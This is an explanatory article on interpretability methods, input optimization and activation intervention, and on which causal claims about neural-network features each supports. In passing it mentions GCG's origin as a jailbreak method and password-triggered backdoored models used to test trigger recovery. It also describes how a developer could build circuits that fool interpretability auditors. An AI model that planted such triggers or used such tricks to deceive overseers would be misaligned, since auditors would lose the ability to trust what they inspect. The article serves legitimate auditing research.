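# Input optimization and activation intervention as evidence that a feature is causal

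## What is claimed when a feature is called causal

Input optimization and activation intervention are two techniques for finding out what an internal part of a neural network does. In input optimization, a researcher searches for an input that makes the part respond strongly. In activation intervention, the researcher changes the part's activation while the network is running and observes the output. Researchers cite evidence from both techniques when they call a part "causal", but the word covers several claims, and the two techniques support different ones.

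### From input to feature to output

Most current work of this kind concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation vector for every token position, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. The model uses the final vector to compute a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 2.7.

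A single number in the activation vector, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also study directions. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activation vectors, and a concept may lie along it. A feature is any direction, neuron or similar unit that someone proposes as a meaningful part of the model's computation. For a direction, the feature value is how far the activation vector extends along it, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the activation vector (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give a feature value of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

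Many proposed features now come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small extra networks that researchers train on a model's activation vectors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a value for each feature from the activation vector h. In the simplest version the formula is

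zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is the encoder vector of feature i and bᵢ is a constant. Training pushes most of these values to zero on any given input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a sum,

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c,

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i and c is another constant.

The input sets a feature's value, and that value may affect the model's output. Input optimization tests only the link from input to feature. A text that drives the value very high gives evidence about what activates the feature, regardless of what the model then writes. An intervention tests the link from feature to output. The researcher overwrites the value, removes it or adds to it, so the result does not depend on whether any input would have produced that change.

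*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls a node between an input and an output in a causal graph a mediator. It classes SAEs themselves as correlational. An SAE supplies candidate features, but only a further experiment can show that the model's output depends on any of them.

### Four claims and what would refute them

The weakest claim is detection, meaning that the feature's value rises when the input has a particular property, such as being in French. The claim would be false if French passages left the value unchanged or if English passages raised it just as much. Detection involves cause and effect, since changing the text changes the value, but it implies nothing about the feature's effect on the output.

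Influence means that changing the feature can change the output, so one successful intervention is enough to establish it. Refuting it is much harder, because the output has to stay the same for every size of change and every prompt the researcher tries. In practice, the more common threat to a claim of influence is a control experiment in which an arbitrary change of the same size affects the output just as much.

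Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran a control of this sort on two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They picked SAE features whose decoder vectors pointed to a coherent set of tokens and removed them one at a time. The median change in the logit of the feature's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparison feature, active at the same position and with a decoder vector of nearly the same length, changed that logit by at most 0.13. This is good evidence of influence, but Liu and Deng tested each feature on a prompt that activates it about as strongly as any known text does, and typical text may be quite different.

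Mediation is a claim about typical text. It holds when an ordinary change in the input affects the output and some of that effect passes through the feature. The standard measure is the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues define as the output on a normal run minus the output on a run where the feature has some other value. To try to refute mediation, a researcher can switch the input from an English sentence to a French one while holding the feature at its English value. If the output changes just as much as it would have otherwise, the feature probably carried none of the effect. (Only probably, because some networks have backup routes that take over when one route stops working.)

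Stability is the claim that a feature plays the same mediating role across a range of contexts. A single context in that range where the feature has no effect, or the opposite effect, refutes the claim. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four language models and found that a direction associated with a concept can promote it in one context and suppress it in another. They conclude that causal influence depends on the direction, the context, and the computation that remains between the feature and the output.

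Neither detection nor influence implies the other. Mediation requires both, along with a connection between them.

Published work often doesn't make clear which claim the evidence supports. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and ranked each claim, and the method behind it, on a scale from association (two things occur together) through intervention (changing one changes the other) to counterfactuals (what would have happened on this very input). The wording of roughly half the claims could be read as meaning more than the method had established. That count depends on how readers interpret verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of wrong results.

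Joshi and colleagues also apply the scale to steering, which means adding a chosen amount of a direction to the activation vector. If adding a direction reliably makes a model more polite, they argue, the researcher has found a way to control politeness. That result does not establish whether the model relies on the direction to set its politeness when it is not being steered. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) make a related complaint about papers that do not state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. For example, patching, which gives a feature the value it had on another input, supports a causal claim only if the change does not also activate a dormant parallel route. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it, so the audit cannot show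 how common the omission is.

### A detector, a lever and a mediator

An invented network makes the differences easy to check by hand. It has one input, three internal units and one output. The input x is 1 if the text is French and 0 if it is not. The units are

A = 2x, B = 0x, C = x,

and the output, which stands for the logit of the token "oui", is

y = 0A + 3B + 2C.

On non-French text, all three units and y are 0. On French text, A is 2, B is 0, C is 1, and y is 2.

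| Unit | Value on other text, then on French | y on other text with the unit set to 1 (normally 0) | y on French text with the unit set to 0 (normally 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the detector | 0, then 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, the lever | 0, then 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C, the mediator | 0, then 1 | 2 | 0 |

Input optimization identifies A and C, and it gives A the higher score even though A has no effect on anything. Setting units to 1 identifies B and C, and B has the larger effect even though no text changes its activation. Only C carries the effect of French text to the output, so a researcher who ranked the units by either test alone would put the wrong one first.

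The lever also shows that an indirect effect depends on the replacement value. Setting B to 1 changes y by 3, so B has a large indirect effect by the definition alone. But B is always 0 on real inputs, so the effect is zero if we only allow replacement values that B takes on those inputs.

A feature can pass both tests without being a mediator. *Representation Without Control* (2026) correctly describes the combination of reading a variable from the activations and steering with it as strictly stronger than either test alone, but the combination can still mislead. The direction that points equally along A and B is an example. French text raises its value from 0 to 1.41, entirely because of A. Adding one unit of the direction raises y by 2.12, entirely because of B. The direction therefore responds to French text and influences "oui", but it transmits nothing from one to the other. With A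 and B both fixed at 0, French text still raises y to 2.

To illustrate stability, suppose also that a later part of the network reverses the sign of C's outgoing weight inside quotation marks. French text then gives y = 2 outside quotation marks and y = −2 inside them. C is a mediator in both cases, but "C promotes oui" is true only outside quotation marks.

Features in real models are rarely this clear-cut. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly follow patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model toward recognizable tokens. One input feature in the paper is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no apparent steering effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature does have some influence on the output,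 but not the influence its label suggests. One output feature makes the model write about hair, although the tokens that activate it most strongly are not hair words. Unlike unit B, it does respond to inputs, but the label "hair" describes its effect on the output and is a poor guide to which inputs activate it.

### An SAE feature has two directions

In the invented network, each unit was one number with one meaning. An SAE feature is more complicated because its encoder and decoder vectors can differ. Liu and Deng describe the encoder vector as reading from the model's activations and the decoder vector as writing into them. Some early SAEs forced the two vectors to be equal, but most current ones do not.

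A feature's encoder and decoder vectors differ partly because features overlap. Suppose feature 1 has the decoder vector (1, 0) and feature 2 has the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder also used (1, 0) for feature 1, an activation vector containing only feature 2 would give feature 1 a value of 0.8, even though feature 1 is absent. The encoder vector (0.6, −0.8) avoids this because its dot product with feature 2's decoder vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, while its dot product with feature 1's decoder vector is still 0.6.

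Among activation vectors of length 1, (0.6, −0.8) activates feature 1 most, so input optimization favours texts that produce activations in that direction. Steering the feature adds multiples of (1, 0), which is 53 degrees away. Much of an optimized text's high score may therefore come from the negative second coordinate, which steering doesn't change.

The gap in trained SAEs is similar in size. Researchers measure it by the cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Liu and Deng found an average of about 0.8 for SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, with early layers as low as 0.55, and much lower values for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 for its own SAE, with lower cosines for features that resembled other features, as the overlap explanation predicts. *Rethinking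 SAE Evaluation* (2026) attributes the mismatch more to sparsity, the requirement that most features stay at zero on any one input, and describes it as natural and necessary because the two vectors serve different functions. The two explanations are compatible, because keeping a feature at zero when only similar features are present is one way to be sparse.

Setting the value of SAE feature i to zero subtracts zᵢdᵢ, the feature's contribution, from the activation vector. As Liu and Deng point out, this intervention cannot confirm a claim about which inputs excite the feature. Such a claim needs separate evidence from inputs.

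*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives an extreme case from a toy model small enough that the true features are known. The usual check on an SAE is whether some decoder vector lines up with a true feature. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features that the toy model represented passed this check, but for two of them the matching SAE unit was never active when the feature was present, despite an alignment above 0.999. The toy model had placed pairs of features at opposite ends of a line, and the SAE had learned one unit for the whole line. Because the encoder cannot output negative values, the unit responded to one end and stayed at zero for the other.

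Ablation, which removes a feature's contribution, had no effect in such cases because the value was already zero. Steering still worked when Bal pushed the same unit in the negative direction. Across five pairs of this kind, steering changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. Someone who ran only the ablation would have concluded that the unit was irrelevant to those features.

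A similar split between detecting and steering appears without SAEs. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) searched three language models for the directions that best detect a concept and best steer toward it. They compared steering directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that a direction could not score better just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detecting and steering directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

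The proposed explanation begins with the mean difference, which is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Steering worked best fairly close to this direction. The best detector differs from it because some of the coordinates that the concept changes also vary a lot for unrelated reasons, and a good detector gives those less weight. A researcher who picks a direction because it detects the concept well, and then steers along it, may therefore see a weak effect even when the model uses the concept.

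## Finding inputs that excite a feature

To support a claim that a feature detects something, a researcher needs inputs that give the feature a high value. The researcher can construct them with input optimization or find them with a dataset search, which runs the model over a corpus and keeps the passages where the value is highest.

### Existing text or constructed text

A dataset search takes nearly the same time however many features are under study, because one pass over the corpus gives values for all of them. Optimization has to start again for each feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for both on a model with 27 billion parameters. Scanning 10 million tokens took about 3,200 seconds of GPU time in total, or 6.3 seconds per target for 512 targets. Two standard optimization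 methods, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), took about 275 and 932 seconds per target. If the scan time is fixed, GCG is faster than the scan for up to 11 targets and EPO for up to three.

A dataset search can only return what the corpus contains, and the corpus is often small. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays top examples for the features of many models, used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens for one of its Gemma-2-9B dashboards, or about 3 million tokens. This is far less text than the model saw in training. Some features never fire on such a sample, and researchers call them dead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, took 1,850 dead SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promotes in the output. These prompts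 activated 62% of the features from the residual stream (the main activation vector, which every layer reads and adds to) and 9.1% of those from the model's MLP layers. Many of the residual-stream features therefore seemed dead only because the corpus lacked text that activates them.

A corpus can also mislead because properties occur together in it. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe a unit in an image model whose optimized image suggests that it responds to fluffy things in general, including ropes. Someone who saw only some of the unit's top dataset images might conclude that it responds to clouds against the sky.

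Optimization does not easily find a rare trigger unless part of the trigger already produces part of the effect. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, then searched for prompts that raised the probability of wrong answers. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither ever recovered a password of two or three tokens, probably because a partial password did not make wrong answers more likely. A corpus that happened to contain the full password would have been more useful.

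### From pixels to tokens

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces input optimization to work on image models by Erhan and colleagues in 2009 and Olah and colleagues in 2017. An image is an array of numbers, so a researcher can compute the gradient of the feature's value f, which gives the rate at which f rises as each pixel gets brighter. The basic update is

x ← x + η∇f(x),

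where x is the image and η is a small step size. Many repetitions turn random noise into an image that excites the feature strongly. Without further constraints the result usually still looks like noise or has very harsh contrast, so researchers add penalties that favour smooth images.

Text can't be changed in small steps, because each token is one entry in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and no token lies a small step from "cat" toward "dog". The model converts every token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which gradient ascent can adjust, but the optimized embedding usually doesn't belong to any token. Replacing it with the nearest real token can greatly reduce the feature's activation, as *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes about earlier attempts. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*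 (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) avoids the approach for a similar reason.

Exhaustive search isn't an option either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token prompts. Even changing a single token in one of them gives about 600,000 alternatives.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 to find prompts that make chat models comply with harmful requests. It uses gradients to select promising substitutions, then tests them by running the model.

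The method relies on a small trick. Looking up a token's embedding gives the same result as multiplying the table of embeddings by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Unlike a lookup, a multiplication has a gradient. One backward pass through the model therefore gives a number for every vocabulary token at every position, estimating how much the feature's value would rise if that token were there. The procedure is then:

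1. Start with a prompt of fixed length, often random tokens.
2. Compute the gradients and shortlist the most promising tokens at each position (512 is a common number).
3. Make a batch of candidates, each of which replaces one token of the prompt with one from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the highest feature value.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 matters because the gradient gives the slope only near the current token's embedding, and a substitution can move far from it. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the current token is at (1, 0) and the slope there is (0.5, 1). Moving to a token at (0, 1) has an estimated gain of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Moving to one at (−1, 2) has an estimated gain of −1 + 2 = 1. The second estimate is twice as large only because the token is twice as far away in the same direction, and the feature's value may start falling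 before that point.

In practice these gradient estimates are poor, though they sometimes identify excellent substitutions. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) checked them on 50 SAE features and found that the substitutions that raised a feature's value were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranking, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top. Most of the tokens at the bottom were punctuation and formatting.

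GCG's results also depend heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompt, the best and worst final values typically differed by 20% of the highest value in the dataset. Starting from a prompt written by a language model worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of configurations.

### Trading the feature's value against fluency

GCG puts no constraint on the text, so its prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues designed EPO to produce more readable ones. It scores a prompt t of n tokens by

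L(t) = f(t) − λ · CE(t),

where f(t) is the feature's value and CE(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy:

CE(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. Lower cross-entropy means more fluent text. Cross-entropy averages 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, for 12-token slices of the Pile, a large training corpus. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

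The weight λ sets the price of disfluency. EPO found these two prompts for the same neuron:

| Prompt | Feature value | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |

The garbled prompt scores better than the readable one when λ is below about 0.66 and worse when λ is above that.

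No single λ suits every feature. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, one neuron in layer 17 reached an activation of 3.03 on a prompt with a cross-entropy of about 4.5 and 3.62 on one with about 9, so the more fluent prompt lowered its activation only slightly. The activation of a neuron in layer 2 rose from 2.59 to 6.71 as the cross-entropy increased from 4.4 to 12.

EPO therefore keeps eight prompts at once, one for each of eight values of the weight λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it makes 32 variants of every prompt by GCG-style substitution and picks the best of all 256 variants for each λ. The same variant can be picked for more than one λ. The final output approximates a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both fluency and feature value. With a single prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

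Both methods get stuck, partly because they change one token at a time. When an important word consists of two tokens, changing only one can produce nonsense, so the search may never reach a better word that requires changing both. EPO restarts every 30 rounds to try to escape. It draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best at that weight and discards the rest. The frontier immediately gets worse, but within 10 rounds it is typically better than before the restart at every level of fluency. A full run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one GPU.

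The fluency penalty can itself produce odd prompts. Shabalin and colleagues found that their prompts kept beginning with fragments such as "increa" and "secon". Their model assigned these fragments a high probability at the start of a text, which lowered the penalty. Putting the usual opening of a chat message before each prompt solved the problem.

They also optimized alignment with each feature's decoder vector instead of the value the SAE's encoder computes. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ greatly, so a prompt that scores well on one measure may not score well on the other. Anyone reporting an optimized prompt should say which quantity the search maximized and, for an SAE feature, check the encoder's value too.

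### Sixty runs on one neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B (L10.N5) in the most detail. They ran EPO 60 times from random starting prompts. The neuron's highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation in each run ranged from 0 to 8.6.

The strongest activations, those above 5, almost always came from phrases that introduce examples, including "for example", "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The neuron also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample". A dataset search would have to cover a lot of text to find these.

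Some prompts combine several triggers, as in "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example". Hardly anyone writes like this, but these combinations often activate the neuron more strongly than a single phrase does. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and that their contributions add up. If that is right, an explanation of L10.N5 should include more than one upstream mechanism, which testing only "for example" would not have revealed.

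Many prompts unrelated to examples also activate the neuron at values below 5, so "L10.N5 detects examples" is a fair description of its high values only. Optimization can't show how often ordinary text produces values that high.

A researcher who ran EPO once and got a maximum of 2.4 would have seen only the mixed region and could easily have concluded that the neuron has no clear meaning. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no strong trigger exists, particularly after one or two runs. Several runs that start from different prompts and arrive at the same theme are much more convincing.

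### Which part of the prompt matters

An optimized prompt contains a lot of filler. Nothing about L10.N5 suggests that it responds to programming a frequency, even though those words appear in one of its strongest prompts. To separate the tokens that activate the neuron from the filler, Thompson and colleagues try 32 replacement tokens at each position and record how far the neuron's value falls.

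The worst and best replacements at a position show how much the neuron depends on the token there. Suppose the neuron's value on a prompt is 8. If even the worst replacement leaves it at 7.8, the token is probably filler. If the worst replacement lowers it to 1 but the best leaves it at 7.5, the position matters, although several tokens can fill it. If even the best replacement lowers it to 2, a high value requires that particular token or one outside the 32 alternatives.

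The test showed that a neuron in layer 2 responds mainly to tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 depend more on earlier context. It was less helpful for neuron 1000 in layer 3. The important tokens there included list markers such as "1:", words for components such as "modules", and "depending", with no obvious connection to explain why they mattered.

Replacing one token at a time can also miss redundant triggers. If either of two phrases is enough to activate a feature, replacing only one changes the activation little, so both seem irrelevant. Replacing them together avoids this mistake.

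This kind of test provides stronger evidence than the prompt itself because it compares texts that differ in one known respect. It works just as well on passages from a corpus.

### Which method finds the highest values

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address the weaknesses they had found in GCG. It first runs a beam search, which builds many prompts in parallel by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. It then improves them with a mixture of gradient-guided substitutions and substitutions drawn from the model's own predictions. The prompts are split into three groups that don't compete with one another, so one early success can't dominate the search. The fluency penalty starts near zero and grows later.

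In a test on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma-2-2B, ADAPT reached a higher value than GCG on 70.4% of the features, higher than EPO on 78.6%, and higher than a method based on beam search alone on 84.0%. EPO beat GCG on only 36.8%.

Graham and colleagues found nearly the opposite for EPO and GCG. Their benchmark has 715 tasks: activating 205 SAE features, rewriting a sentence in 500 stories to change the model's next word, and finding what triggers hidden behaviours in 10 models. Their main SAE results cover 102 features from Gemma-2-2B, on which EPO beat GCG 92.4% of the time.

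The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw feature values, however garbled the text. They also gave GCG six independent attempts, while EPO used its budget on related prompts at different levels of fluency. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excluded most of GCG's output. The lower limit removes texts that score as fluent because they repeat the same word. So GCG may be better for finding how high a feature's value can go, and EPO for finding a readable text that gets it fairly high.

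Graham and colleagues also introduced two variants of EPO that can change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist periodically shows the current prompts to GPT-4o and adds its suggestions to the population. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a few random others, and has a second language model rewrite the rest. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60% of features. EPO-Assist did so on 57%, but the confidence interval runs from 47% to 66%, so its advantage may not be real.

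It is less clear that a fluency penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues added one to GCG, and larger penalties lowered feature values. Three people rated how well prompts for 60 features showed each feature's known pattern. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. However, one rater was an author, and full marks required a prompt to match the dataset examples, so a prompt that revealed a new kind of trigger could have lost a point.

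Whether optimization beats a dataset search depends a lot on the size of the corpus and on how fluent the text has to be:

- On an SAE feature from GPT-2, Shabalin and colleagues beat the highest value in about 3 million tokens on their first try.
- For L10.N5, EPO's prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 scored 1 to 1.5 higher than comparable passages from 500 million tokens.
- For random directions in Pythia-12B, a search of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO once Thompson and colleagues excluded prompts with a cross-entropy above 6.

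A newer approach replaces the search with a trained generator. De Schamphelaere and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text that produces activation vectors close to it. Their main test targeted whole activation vectors from real passages, which is harder than exciting one feature because every coordinate has to match. On 64 of these targets, the best of eight generated texts had an average cosine of 0.81 with the target, compared with 0.56 for the best passage in 10 million tokens, 0.40 for EPO and 0.39 for GCG. Generating 64 texts took 3.35 seconds per target, excluding the considerable compute needed to train the generator.

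The results on single SAE features were more mixed. Eight generated texts were enough to activate 89% of 512 features, but they exceeded the highest activation in the corpus on only 31%. The generator never activated 6.5% of the features in 64 attempts, and it did particularly poorly on rare features and those that track position in a list or table.

The optimized texts were also less varied than corpus examples. When a language model described each feature from these texts, its description covered 38% of the new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. Optimized texts tend to show one strong trigger clearly, so researchers still need a dataset search to find the full range of what a feature detects.

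### Does optimization give a causal grounding?

Cardoso and colleagues claim that optimization has another advantage, which they call "causal grounding". They point out that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They say optimization avoids the accidental associations in a fixed corpus because an optimized input causes the feature to activate.

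Input optimization does show that a text causes the feature's value, but so does running the model on a passage from a corpus. In both cases, finding out which property of the text is responsible takes controlled changes, such as token substitution. Unlike a corpus search, optimization can produce texts that the corpus lacks. If every French passage in a corpus is about cooking, only new text can show whether the feature detects French or cooking.

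*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes causal analyses among the methods that can give plausible explanations of random networks. Input optimization has a similar problem. Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to 50 random directions in each of seven layers and found prompts that aligned with them much more strongly than 1,024 random prompts did. High alignment therefore doesn't show that a direction means anything. A useful control is to run the same search on random directions, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and check whether the prompts for the real feature share a theme that the control prompts lack.

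None of this is evidence about whether the feature affects the output. Features in real models can fire without affecting it, as unit A does in the invented network.

Saini and colleagues also measured behaviour. They used EPO to find eight-token prompts that move a model's activation vector away from a direction associated with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. When they added these prompts to test questions, they report a sycophancy rate of 49.9%, against a comparison rate of 79.2%. This is good evidence that the prompts change behaviour, but it doesn't show that they do so through the chosen direction. Any prompt changes many features at once, and they chose the final prompts partly for their effect on behaviour in validation data. To isolate the direction's contribution, they would have to keep the prompt the same and change the activation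 vector directly.

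## Checking whether optimized inputs reflect ordinary behaviour

An optimized input shows that a feature can reach a high value, but ordinary inputs may raise the same feature in a different way. Suppose a feature's value is

p + 5 · max(0, q − 1),

where p measures how French a text is, from 0 to 1, and q measures some other property that never exceeds 1 on ordinary text. The second term is then 0 on everything people actually write, and the feature is a French detector. An optimizer that finds a string of tokens with q = 3 gets 10 from the second term. That is ten times as much as the most French text can produce, and the string doesn't have to contain any French.

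An optimized string can activate a feature without showing what that feature does on ordinary text. Running the model on the string again won't expose this problem, because it will only confirm the activation. Researchers have deliberately built networks whose optimized inputs are misleading in this way, and have found signs of the same problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. Most of this work concerns image models, where input optimization has a longer history.

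### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, designed a "fooling circuit" that changes what input optimization shows for a unit but barely changes how the unit responds to photographs. They started with Inception-V1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. In their example, one existing unit, F, responds to feathers and another, D, responds to donuts. They added a classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from an optimization run. Three more units combine the results:

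B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as D and F ever get. With k = 100 and some invented values for D and F, the circuit works like this:

| Image | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 2 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Photograph of a donut | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Image during optimization | 30 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

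On photographs, unit A copies the feather unit, F. During optimization, A copies the donut unit instead, and C stays at 0 whatever the value of F, so the gradient carries no information about feathers. The optimization therefore produces an image of a donut, even though A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

The classifier can easily tell optimized images from photographs because optimization starts from random noise and never produces images that resemble photographs. It was right on 99.49% of test images. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer a circuit of this kind, so that optimizing an input for one unit produced the optimized image of an unrelated unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a small modification, they could make the optimization produce any picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa.

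Their other method, silent units, needs no classifier and works much like the term 5 · max(0, q − 1). They added an extra unit to each original one, with a constant so negative that no training photograph activates it. Optimized images usually drive units far beyond the range that photographs reach, so these images do activate the extra unit, and the search moves toward the pattern set by that unit's weights. In one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, all 512 units produced nearly the same optimized image, while the network's accuracy did not change. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise didn't prevent the manipulation.

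Both methods require access to the network's weights, which a developer trying to mislead an outside auditor would have. The auditor might still notice, because units D and F keep their original optimized images, and anyone who examined the inputs to A could spot the mismatch. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that a search that stops below a chosen feature value might avoid silent units, though they expect a determined developer would find another trick.

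Dataset examples are open to attack too. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) fine-tuned image networks so that every image very close to a chosen target gave high activations. A second term in the training objective kept the network's outputs near their original values. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, this changed both the optimized images and the top dataset images, and most channels in the attacked layer ended up with the same ones. In one of the attacked layers, though, the ranking of images by activation changed fairly little overall. An attacker only has to move a few images to the top, so there is good reason to sample the middle of a feature's range as well as its peak.

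### Networks that nobody manipulated

Geirhos and colleagues then tested an ordinary Inception-V1. If an optimized "cat" image shows what the network responds to in cats, it and photographs of cats should activate many of the same units in the layers before the last. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high when the same units are the most active for both. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of two photographs from different classes.

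Optimized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to an optimized cat image as to a photograph of a flower or a pizza. The score rose only in the last third, where some increase is expected because the search maximizes a unit in the last layer.

A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would give this result. The follow-up test used photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from these datasets were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs. A moderate change in the kind of photograph therefore can't explain the result, although optimized images may be far stranger than any photograph.

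The test used only ten classes and one network. It compares patterns of activation without tracing which connections carry the signal, so "path" is a slightly imprecise word for what it measures. Still, it is good evidence that these optimized images are a poor guide to how the network's early and middle layers process photographs.

Two more recent papers support the same conclusion. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested how networks classify images that two standard methods had optimized for particular classes. ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of one method's images and 29% of the other's to the right class, even though the search had maximized that class's score. The images must have raised the scores of other classes even more. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) studied attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. When the method behind the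 maps optimized freely for a class, it could make convolutional networks predict that class from an all-black image for at least 92.8% of targets. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimization must have created the pattern that the network recognized.

### What a maximum can guarantee

A better optimizer would not remove the problem entirely. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for an idealized visualization that gives the exact inputs where a feature's value f is highest and lowest, and the value of f at each. They assume that f and the input space are both bounded, as when pixels lie between 0 and 1. They let the user apply any rule to predict f on a new input.

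With no other information, the user can always guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum and never be off by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every function f, there is another function with the same visualization for which the rule's prediction is off by at least half the range on some input.

For example, suppose a function of one variable has a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. It could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb to 1, or it could climb to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. Both functions have the same visualizations, but at x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction of that value from the visualizations is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

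A second theorem rules out a weaker guarantee, that the user can tell whether f is closer to its maximum or its minimum on a new input. Both theorems still hold if the user knows that f is monotonic or piecewise linear. Knowing that f is convex only reduces the error the user can't rule out from half the range to a quarter. Guaranteeing exact prediction requires much stronger knowledge, for example that f is constant or is a straight line over a single input dimension.

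These worst-case results establish that misleading functions exist, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces them. The same reasoning applies to a short list of top dataset examples, so it gives no reason to prefer those examples to optimized inputs. It also depends on the user seeing only the extremes. A researcher who measures the feature on many other inputs knows more, but still has no guarantee about the inputs they didn't measure.

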